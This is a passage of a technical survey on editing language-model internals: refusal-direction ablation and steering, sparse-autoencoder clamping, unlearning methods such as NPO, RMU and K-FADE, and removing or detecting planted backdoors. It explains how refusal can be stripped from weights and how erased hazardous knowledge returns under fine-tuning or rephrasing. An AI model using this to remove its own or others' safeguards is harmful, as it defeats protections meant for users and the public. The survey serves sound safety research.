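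Steering instead adds αv, where α is the same number for every input. A negative α discourages the behaviour, but it shifts activations that contain little of v just as much as those that contain a lot. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a reflection, h − 2(h·v)v, which reverses the component along v and so swaps a concept for its opposite.

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its activations. Much of the interest in directional ablation comes from this finding.

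Developers usually apply the edit at every layer, because if they remove v at only one, a later layer can add it back. Each layer of a language model computes its output from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds that output to the total.

The same edit can go into the weights. Suppose part of a layer adds Wx to the total, where W is a weight matrix and x is what that part has computed so far. Replacing W with

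W' = W − v(vᵀW)

makes it add Wx − (v·Wx)v instead, which is the old output with its component along v removed. If the developer does this to everything that writes to the total, including the matrix that turns words into the first activations, the total never contains any v. The model then needs no extra code and runs at its normal speed. Nobody can undo the edit by deleting a line of code, as they could with a run-time edit. But the weights that recognise when to produce the behaviour may still be there, and further training can teach the model to write along v again.

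### What the affine versions correct

Directional ablation is a special case of LEACE. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two edits are identical if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, because whitening then does nothing and LEACE's formula needs no offset.

Real activations rarely meet these conditions. Deleting v still makes the two averages equal at the layer where the developer computed v, so it achieves linear guardedness there on the fitting data, but it moves the activations further than necessary.

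In the gender example, the averages for women and men scored 7.8 and 2.8, and ablation moved both to zero. An affine edit, which combines a matrix with a fixed offset, can send them to the score halfway between, 5.3:

h' = h − ((h − m)·v)v,

where m is the overall average activation. Both class averages then move only 2.5 and meet at (3.5, 4). Whitening can reduce the overall change further.

These corrections protect the model's other abilities, but they don't make the erasure more thorough. Even with them, using one layer's direction at all the other layers isn't justified, because the difference between the averages may point in a different direction there.

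### A direction for clarifying questions

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested how much of a behaviour one direction controls. The test used 100 everyday requests that conflicted mildly with the values developers train into models, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer, which Jalal-Kamali calls a "derail". A panel of language models labelled each reply by majority vote.

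A linear probe could predict derails from the activation just before the reply began. Its balanced accuracy peaked at 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. But a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of these replies, reached 0.72, so some of the signal came from ambiguity in the requests. A probe's success also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, and testing that requires editing the activations.

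Jalal-Kamali computed the direction at layer 40 of 80 from half of the requests, then steered the model along it on the other half. The share of derails rose with the steering strength α, from 0% at α = −12 to 4% at −6, 16% at −3, 40% at 0 (no steering), 50% at 3, 60% at 6 and 86% at 12. The replies stayed fluent even though the strongest pushes were about as large as the activations themselves, which had a median length of 12.1 at that layer.

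For the ablation test, Jalal-Kamali deleted the same direction at all 80 layers. The researcher then swapped the roles of the two halves of the requests and computed a new direction from the other half.

| Derails among 50 requests | No edit | Direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random direction is an important control, because deleting anything from a network's activations might disturb a delicate behaviour. Removing it changed the text of 42 replies in one split and 44 in the other but had almost no effect on the number of derails. Under the real ablation, 14 requests in the first split stopped producing a derail and 2 started, and in the second split 18 stopped and none started.

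After the ablation, between 10% and 18% of the requests still produced a derail. That would be a good result for a developer who wants fewer unnecessary questions, but a poor one if the behaviour were dangerous, because someone who can try many requests needs only a few to work.

The remaining derails may be partly due to an imprecise estimate of the direction. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so deleting one of them would leave √(1 − 0.82²), or about 57%, of the length of a vector pointing along the other. More examples would improve the estimate, but they wouldn't help if some derails don't involve this direction. Steering at −12 did stop every derail in the test, which suggests that strong enough steering can override a mechanism that survives ablation.

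Training a more elaborate predictor to find the direction did not help. Jalal-Kamali tried one with a penalty on large weights, and it separated new requests about as well as the difference between averages did. But the directions it found from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29, so the difference between averages was more reliable at this sample size.

Even a direction with a clear effect may not correspond to a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task but towards an unrelated one when added together. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction tested at one strength will do the same thing at another, or that two edits that are safe separately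 will be safe together.

### Editing sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a finer choice of what to edit. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them at or near zero. Its decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature i, and approximately rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its feature's strength fᵢ and adding the results. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Clamping a feature means setting its strength to a chosen value c, which adds (c − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation.

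Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models from Google, using the biology questions from WMDP. To avoid counting lucky guesses as knowledge, they used only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the older model, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

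One feature in that model was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues clamped it while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. The probability began to fall only when they clamped the feature to between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model gave one wrong answer a probability above 99%.

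A likely reason is that the feature holds only part of the information. Setting it to zero removes its own contribution, but other features, and the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct, can still support the right answer. Clamping it to a negative value also adds evidence against that answer. The feature's highest recorded strength was 10.88, so zeroing it moved the activation by at most about 11 units, while clamping it to −20 could move it by about 31.

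The result looks more like suppression than removal. The edited model still answered correctly in 5 of the 24 orders of the options, about as often as guessing would. But it was 99% sure of a wrong answer, which is unlikely for a model that is guessing. Farrell and colleagues suggest that such an edit might replace the old information with new, false information instead of destroying it.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped several features at once in the newer model, Gemma 2 2B. Ten features worked better than 20 or 50 when side effects were measured by the rise in the model's prediction error on ordinary web text. They also compared clamping with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the weights to disrupt activations on hazardous text. Both methods could lower WMDP scores by similar amounts. Clamping raised the prediction error on web text less than RMU did, but it did more damage to answers on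 unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

Another of their experiments tested whether the direction of the push mattered. They kept the biology features as detectors but, whenever one became active, pushed along a randomly chosen feature's direction instead of its own. This worked much less well than the real edit in Gemma 2 2B, but about as well in the older model. The SAE may therefore have served mainly to recognise biology questions in the older model, where any large disturbance would have spoiled the answers.

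Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by clamping less often. Farrell and colleagues had clamped a feature whenever its strength was above zero. Khoriaty and colleagues found that strengths are rarely exactly zero, so this rule could also apply to harmless text. Their first variant, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses the biology features only as detectors. When any of them passes the threshold, it assigns a large negative value to a different feature, which an automatic labelling system had linked to refusal.

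They tested both on the version of Gemma 2 2B without chat training. The right-hand column averages four MMLU subjects: history, geography, human ageing and computer science.

| Edit | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp brought the WMDP score close to the 25% expected from guessing but lowered the score on the other subjects by 3.6 points, while RMU did not lower it. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours clamping, because they chose their features by contrasting hazardous biology with safe biology, while RMU had only general Wikipedia text as its retain set.

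Refusal Clamp detects the subject of biology and then disrupts the model, which makes it closer to a filter inside the network than to removal of the knowledge. When Khoriaty and colleagues searched automatically for strings of text that would bring back the hazardous answers, the models edited with Refusal Clamp and with RMU both produced gibberish. The researchers treat this as weak evidence of robustness, because others had already broken established unlearning methods using more computing power. They also note that anyone with the weights can run the model without the clamping code.

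*CRISP* (2026) uses SAE features to make a lasting change instead. It finds features at several layers that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set, then fine-tunes the model to stop activating them. Another term in the training objective keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. The finished model runs without the SAE, so there is no clamping code to delete. *CRISP* reports better results on WMDP than earlier methods in two language models, with general abilities and harmless knowledge of the same field largely intact. However, even when the chosen features show low activity, the model could still hold the knowledge in a form they don't capture.

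*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, 2026) concludes that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for analysing these image generators but have important limitations when used to manipulate them.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

All of these methods need examples of what they are meant to remove. That is a serious problem for backdoors, where the developer may never have seen the behaviour.

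People now download many models that strangers have edited. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. Most come from individuals, and anyone who edits a model's weights could also plant a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a user could switch off an unknown backdoor by steering. They used 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

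One of the directions tested needed no knowledge of the trigger because it came from six general questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. As with the derail probe, a direction that helps detect a behaviour doesn't necessarily control it. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

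A direction built from the trigger itself worked better. But a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor and could test for it directly.

Finding the trigger first is hard too. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier case, in which the defender knows the planted behaviour and the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028, rather than an arbitrary string. They trained steering vectors that produced the behaviour and compared them with SAE features to work out what the trigger meant. This worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented in 2026, covers a wider range of attacks, including a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some of the techniques it tested could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

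Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to pick a letter, while a written answer has to stay coherent over many words, each affected by the edit. The same caution applies to the clamping results above, which measured what the model had kept mainly by testing it on four multiple-choice subjects.

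Testers need to measure whether an edit worked as carefully as they measure the damage it does. If a backdoor trigger makes a model return one fixed refusal, a tester who searches only for that exact sentence will count a reworded refusal as a success. The test should check whether the edited model gives the answer it would have given without the trigger.

### When later layers compensate

Even when a developer deletes the right part of a network, other parts can take over its work, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of single attention layers, which move information between words, while a language model completed factual statements. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some late layers that normally suppress the leading answer also suppressed it less.

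They detected this by comparing a part's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the part adds to the score of the right answer through its own output. The total effect is how much the score falls when they remove the part and let all later layers respond. If a part directly adds 3 points but removing it lowers the score by only 1, the later layers have made up the other 2.

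*The Hydra Effect* found backups in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop them. Dropout therefore can't explain the backups in that model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several families of models when they removed individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one prompt to another. Sometimes it left the answer with a higher score than before the removal. Part of the repair occurred because these models rescale the final activation to a standard size before producing an answer, so removing one contribution can make the remaining ones count for more. This rescaling made up for as much as about 30% of a head's direct effect. Some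 of the rest came from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop doing so once it is gone.

Directional ablation at every layer prevents later layers from restoring the component along v, but they could still produce the same behaviour through other directions. Self-repair could therefore be another reason some derails remained, although its effect can't be distinguished from that of an imprecise direction using Jalal-Kamali's counts.

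The amount of self-repair varies between prompts, so an edit that works on a small test set may fail on requests that trigger a backup. Self-repair can also mislead a developer who is looking for what to delete. If either of two parts can produce a behaviour without the other, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The behaviour disappears only when both are removed.

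## How do unlearning methods change a model's weights?

Most unlearning methods train a finished model a little further to minimise a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the retain loss stays low as long as the model handles the retain set as before, and λ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in whether the forget loss acts on the probabilities of the model's answers or on the activations in a middle layer. Other methods focus mainly on which weights to change and in which direction.

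### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more likely. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the forget loss is

L = E[log π(y|x)],

where E is the average over the forget set. Lowering this loss makes the original answers less likely.

The method is meant to reverse training, but it starts from the final weights and changes them along a new path. Shankar and colleagues conclude that this leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

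Gradient ascent can also ruin the model. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and a score z determines the probability p of the one it should forget, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is only 0.1 when p is 0.9 but rises to 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore has the strongest effect on z when the model has already stopped giving the answer, and every update changes weights that other abilities depend on.

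In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make a model forget two authors from the TOFU benchmark. Forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped steeply, an example of what they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 7B forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark. The model's TOFU score for general usefulness fell from 0.62 to 0.00. Forget quality was only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, because the broken model did not resemble the reference model. Adding a retain loss raised usefulness to 0.56 but hardly improved forget quality.

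### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to stop pushing once an answer has become unlikely. They adapted it from a method that trains chat models on pairs of better and worse replies. NPO has no better replies and treats every answer in the forget set as a worse one. Its forget loss is

L = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β)],

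where π₀ is the probability under the original model, before unlearning, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero, which it approaches as the answer's probability does.

The gradient for each answer is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

At the start π equals π₀, so w is 1. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. A smaller β makes w fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

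The fading protects the rest of the model, but it can also leave the earlier layers mostly unchanged. The loss depends only on the probability of the answer, so it falls to nearly zero if the network learns to block the answer in its last few layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods by trying to make a model forget 20 of the 200 authors in TOFU. Only NPO with a retain loss passed their threshold for forget quality, a p-value of 0.05, and kept most of the model's usefulness. After they rebalanced the two losses, it could also make the model forget 100 authors. Gradient ascent often produced gibberish, and models trained to say "I don't know" sometimes gave that answer to common-sense questions. NPO produced fluent but wrong answers about forgotten authors.

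Zhang and colleagues were surprised that a stronger retain loss improved forget quality, up to a point. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. A reference model would behave similarly, since it was trained on many answers about authors but none about the ones being forgotten.

### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues object to NPO's comparison with the original model. Since w starts near 1 for every answer, NPO begins as gradient ascent and damages the model most early on. The comparison also misallocates the weights later in training. If two answers have both fallen to a probability of 0.01, one from 0.9 and the other from 0.02, their weights at β = 1 are 0.022 and 0.67. NPO therefore pushes about 30 times harder on the answer that the original model was already unlikely to give.

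Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model and corrects for the length of the answer instead. If |y| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, the loss is

L = (2/β) · E[log(1 + π(y|x)^(β/|y|))].

The full version has an additional margin term, which Fan and colleagues usually set to zero. Raising π to the power 1/|y| gives the typical probability of a single token, so a long answer no longer counts as unlikely just because it is long. The weight on each answer becomes

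w = (1/|y|) · 2π^(β/|y|) / (1 + π^(β/|y|)).

SimNPO gives a 5-token answer four times the weight of a 20-token answer that is equally likely per token. Fan and colleagues wanted this because NPO had done worse on short answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. As with NPO, the weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which limits how deep the unlearning goes.

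On the ten-author test, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99, with usefulness at 0.58 compared with 0.57. It did less well on MUSE, a benchmark of real news articles and books. On questions about the news articles to forget, the original model scored 62.9 and a reference model 33.3. NPO lowered the score only to 56.9 and SimNPO to 44.8, so both removed too little. Both also removed too much knowledge of the news they were supposed to keep, with NPO scoring 37.6 and SimNPO 39.7 compared with the reference model's 53.8.

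### RMU

Other methods ignore the answer and disrupt the activations that lead to it. The best known is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. An early form, which Li and colleagues called CUT, shifted activations on hazardous text along their novice-minus-expert direction. RMU uses a random vector instead. In the notation of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, its forget loss is

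L = E[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²],

where h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, u is a random vector that stays fixed throughout training, c sets how far along u the target lies, and the sum runs over the tokens in a text. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and original activations on the retain set.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by the matrix W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so its activation h equals x. A token from the forget set has x = (1, 2). With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, the target activation is cu = (3, 4). The activation is 2 below the target in each coordinate, so the forget loss is 2² + 2² = 8.

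The gradient of this loss with respect to W is 2(h − c·u)xᵀ, which is [[−4, −8], [−4, −8]]. Taking a step of size 0.05 in the opposite direction gives

W = [[1.2, 0.4], [0.2, 1.4]].

The token's activation is now (2, 3), and the loss has dropped to 2.

The step also changes the activations for other text. A retain-set token with input (2, 0) now produces (2.4, 0.4) instead of (2, 0). The retain loss couldn't prevent this because its gradient is zero until the weights have moved, so it only takes effect on the second step. With λ = 2, that step moves the forget-set activation to (2.34, 3.34) and brings the retain-set activation back to (2.28, 0.28). Further steps approach W = [[1, 1], [0, 2]], which maps the forget-set token to (3, 4) and the retain-set token to (2, 0).

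Both goals are possible here because only the forget-set token uses the second input number. If a harmless token also had the input (1, 2), no matrix could change the output for one token without changing it for the other. Li and colleagues saw something similar with CUT, which largely preserved scores on college biology and computer science but greatly lowered them on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set.

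Li and colleagues got better results using general Wikipedia text as the retain set than using text closely matched to the forget set, because the model relearned the hazardous material when the two sets were too similar. They computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the harm to general ability.

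### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change a model's activations, as RMU does, but don't train them toward a target. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) applies this idea to harmful replies in general. Training changes the activations on harmful text until they no longer point in their original direction, and a retain loss penalizes changes to activations on other text.

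Xiao and colleagues give the formula for a close relative called MLP Breaking, which works on the outputs of feed-forward layers (the parts of a network that process each token separately):

L = E[Σ max(0, h(t)·h₀(t) / ‖h₀(t)‖²)],

where h₀(t) is the original output and h(t) the new one. The fraction is 1 before training, when the two are the same, and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum removes any reward for pushing further.

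A loss that depends only on the angle of the activations neither rewards nor penalises changes in their length. In the circuit-breaker experiments, the activations often grew much longer once the mechanism took effect, so a developer can tell from them when a circuit breaker has fired. Leaving examples of the model refusing harmful requests out of the retain data made the model relatively more robust but reduced its general capabilities.

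### LUNAR

RMU and circuit breakers tend to leave a model incoherent on the forbidden subject. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, wanted it to say that it cannot answer. Their method, LUNAR, begins with prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about people who don't exist. *TULIP* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, writes the direction from the forget set to these prompts as

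r = E_decline[a₀(x)] − E_forget[a₀(x)],

where a₀(x) is the original output of one feed-forward layer for prompt x. The training loss is

L = E_forget[‖a(x) − a₀(x) − c·r‖] + E_retain[‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖],

where a(x) is the layer's new output and c sets the size of the shift. With c = 1, the average output for the forget set lands exactly on the average output for the declined prompts.

RMU pulls every forget-set activation towards one point, whereas LUNAR shifts them all by the same vector. Even if LUNAR's training succeeded perfectly, the differences between forgotten facts would remain in the shifted activations. A good LUNAR score is therefore much stronger evidence that the model declines to answer than that it has lost the facts.

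LUNAR changes only one weight matrix, which Shen and colleagues say makes it 20 times more efficient. They also report that it did 2.9 to 11.7 times better than earlier methods on a score that combines forgetting and usefulness, and that it withstood attacks by attackers with access to the weights.

### K-FADE

All the methods so far estimate side effects from a small batch of retain-set text at each step. K-FADE, from *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026), first measures how much changing the weights in each direction affects the model's behaviour on the whole retain set. It then changes the weights mostly in directions that barely affect that behaviour.

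McKinney and colleagues measure side effects by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next word the same probability and grows as they disagree. For a small weight change δ, the divergence on the retain set is approximately

½ δᵀGδ,

where G is a matrix describing curvature, or how quickly the divergence rises in each direction. If g is the gradient of the model's error on the forget set, the step that raises this error most for a given amount of divergence points along G⁻¹g.

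In a two-weight example, let g = (1, 1) and let G have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both weights affect the forget set equally, but the retain set is 100 times more sensitive to the first. Gradient ascent would move both weights equally, while K-FADE moves along (0.01, 1), which barely changes the first. For the same rise in forget-set error, K-FADE causes about 25 times less divergence on the retain set.

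G has a row and a column for every weight, so in a real model it is too large to store. McKinney and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC, an older technique that describes the curvature of each weight matrix separately, using two much smaller matrices. One is computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its output. They also add a small constant to the diagonal because G is often nearly impossible to invert.

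McKinney and colleagues needed one such step on TOFU. On WMDP, they took four steps for biology and four for cybersecurity, recomputed the curvature each time, and changed only feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6. The kind of approximation some earlier methods used, which ignores how weights interact, did much more damage for the same forget quality.

They then tested whether the unlearning would survive more training. They assumed someone could fine-tune all the weights, and used three kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers and a small part of the forget set. They compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, a method that trains the model towards harmless but coherent replies. All three failed the test, with nearly all the lost accuracy on WMDP biology returning after 200 training steps. Wikipedia text alone restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE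 held up better against Wikipedia but not against the biology papers.

A developer who still controls the weights can repair some of this. The unlearning update is the difference between the model's weights after and before unlearning, so a developer can save it and later add it to the fine-tuned model:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

This lowered the biology score again, even for models trained on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE's update. A company offering fine-tuning as an online service could do this cheaply for each customer.

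### EMBER

K-FADE and most of the methods before it change the middle of the network. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, point out that some knowledge about a concept is already present in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. For example, the embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand" should share some information related to Harry Potter.

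Their method, EMBER, looks for such shared parts. It approximates each embedding as a sum of features:

e_t ≈ Σ Y_(i,t) z_i,

where e_t is the embedding of token t, z_i is the direction of feature i, and Y_(i,t) is how strongly that feature appears in the token. Each feature may appear in only 1% of the tokens, which encourages it to stand for something specific. EMBER keeps the features that are much stronger in tokens found only in text about the concept than in tokens found only in neutral text. A language model then checks that their tokens fit the concept. Finally, EMBER subtracts these features from the concept's tokens:

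new e_t = e_t − s · Σ Y_(i,t) z_i,

where the sum now covers only the chosen features and s is the strength of the edit. Setting s to 1 removes exactly what the method found, but larger values often worked better.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis. For each concept, it changed the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise of the same size to the same embeddings lowered accuracy only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters.

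That is still well above guessing, and Suslik and colleagues intend EMBER mainly as an addition to other methods. In Gemma 2 2B, adding it to RMU lowered accuracy on the erased concept from 43.4% to 29.9% and raised accuracy on similar subjects from 72.4% to 80.8%. Adding it to CRISP, which trains a model to stop activating chosen SAE features, also improved both measures. However, when these models had to write answers instead of choosing them, they answered slightly more questions about the erased concept correctly with EMBER than without it.

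The edits mostly damage the model's handling of words that belong to the erased concept. After EMBER and another edit had erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The edits also cover only English tokens, so the model may still draw on the concept when questioned in another language.

### Scores on WMDP and TOFU

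McKinney and colleagues compared three methods on Zephyr-7B. The last column shows the average KL divergence per token from the original model on 30,000 everyday instructions.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

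All three methods end a few points above the 25% expected from guessing and lose less than two points on MMLU. The standard error on the biology questions is 1.3 points, so the scores are too close to separate the methods. They do differ in the last column and in the models' replies. The model edited with ELM answered simple requests for computer code with irrelevant text, while those edited with RMU and K-FADE wrote gibberish when a harmless prompt mentioned something like viruses.

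These methods clearly improve on earlier ones. Li and colleagues tested LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other losses, on the same model. It lowered the MMLU score by 13 points and still left the biology score at 59.5%. CUT reduced the biology score to 29.3% while lowering MMLU by 1.5 points. In the larger Yi-34B, it reduced the biology score from 76.3% to 30.9% but lowered MMLU by 3.9 points.

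The loss of general ability also depends heavily on the set-up, so a small loss in one paper doesn't guarantee a small loss in another model. Xiao and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B, with retain text from the same fields as the forget set and a filtered version of the questions. The model scored 26.7% on biology, but its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. In a separate run on cybersecurity, it scored 28.7% and its MMLU score fell to 52.8%.

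McKinney and colleagues made Llama 2 7B forget 20 of the 200 authors in TOFU. For each method, they reported the run with the highest product of forget quality and usefulness. The last column shows how closely the model's answers about the other 180 authors match the correct wording, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Forget quality | General usefulness | Remaining authors |
|---|---|---|---|
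| Reference model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Gradient ascent looks harmless here only because the chosen run had unlearned little. K-FADE came closest to the reference model, but its answers about authors it was supposed to remember matched the correct wording only about half as well. The usefulness score understates this loss because it also covers real authors and world facts, which the methods left mostly intact. K-FADE's answers about the forgotten authors sometimes broke down into repeated names, which a reference model's would not.

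McKinney and colleagues argue that how close a model gets to random guessing on WMDP is a poor measure of unlearning. They prefer benchmarks that measure side effects more carefully and test whether the unlearning survives a limited amount of fine-tuning.

### Training away a backdoor

Weight changes can target behaviours as well as facts. To remove a backdoor with a known trigger, a developer can train the model on text that contains the trigger followed by a normal continuation, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. A backdoor nobody has found is harder to remove. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, June 2026) reports that training away one backdoor can suppress others that the developer never targeted.

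The researchers used six models from three families, with up to 8 billion parameters, and tried to give each model eight backdoors. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "my name is Bob" or "my name is Alice". Each trigger was three unusual words in sequence. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time, using 20 training steps in which 1% of the texts contained its trigger, and measured how often the other seven still worked.

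In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Removal had little effect on general ability, with scores on three standard benchmarks mostly within a point of the control's.

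Removing a backdoor also affected backdoors added at a different stage of training. The developers of the Gaperon model family had planted French and German backdoors during the original training run. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either one removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added much later.

To find out when removing one backdoor also suppresses others, researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. Removing one backdoor suppressed a second when it changed the same parts by similar amounts as removing the second directly. The second backdoor kept working at nearly full strength until the changes became similar enough, and then it failed quickly.

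Bouger and colleagues suggest a defence in which a developer deliberately plants backdoors and then trains them away, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. Fixed-sentence backdoors are a problem for this plan because removing the other kinds barely affected them, and an attacker could well want a fixed output.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of the triggers may explain part of the result, since the models may have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three rare words. In a small follow-up, they replaced the trigger for the positive-tone backdoor with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-tone backdoor, but removing the positive-tone backdoor still weakened the French one.

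## Does erased knowledge stay hidden when the question is rephrased?

Researchers usually test unlearning with fixed questions in one language and look only at the model's most likely answer. An ordinary user can rephrase a question, translate it, request a different answer format, or ask it a hundred times, all without changing the weights. When testers do this, erased knowledge often reappears, although some of the reported recovery rates also count lucky guesses.

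### Six methods on one model

The most direct comparison is from August 2026. Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods. These include NPO, SimNPO and RMU, described earlier, and AltPO, which makes the original answer less likely and a plausible invented one more likely.

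SPUL and ICUL add material to the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. SPUL adds a few trained vectors, which the model processes as if they were words. ICUL adds sample questions and answers, including a wrong answer to the question the user is asking.

| Method | Forget quality, 40 questions | Forget quality, 400 questions | Leaks under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.5% |
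| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

The prompt-based methods' scores fell sharply as the forget set grew from 2 authors to 20, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the adversarial test. The drop is largely due to the number of questions, because forget quality is a p-value, and the same difference between two models gives a lower p-value when there are more questions. TOFU uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. SPUL's score fell from 0.266 on 40 questions to 0.001 on 400, but by the test's standard formula, its gap from the reference model shrank from about 0.22 to about 0.14. ICUL's gap shrank from about 0.20 to about 0.12.

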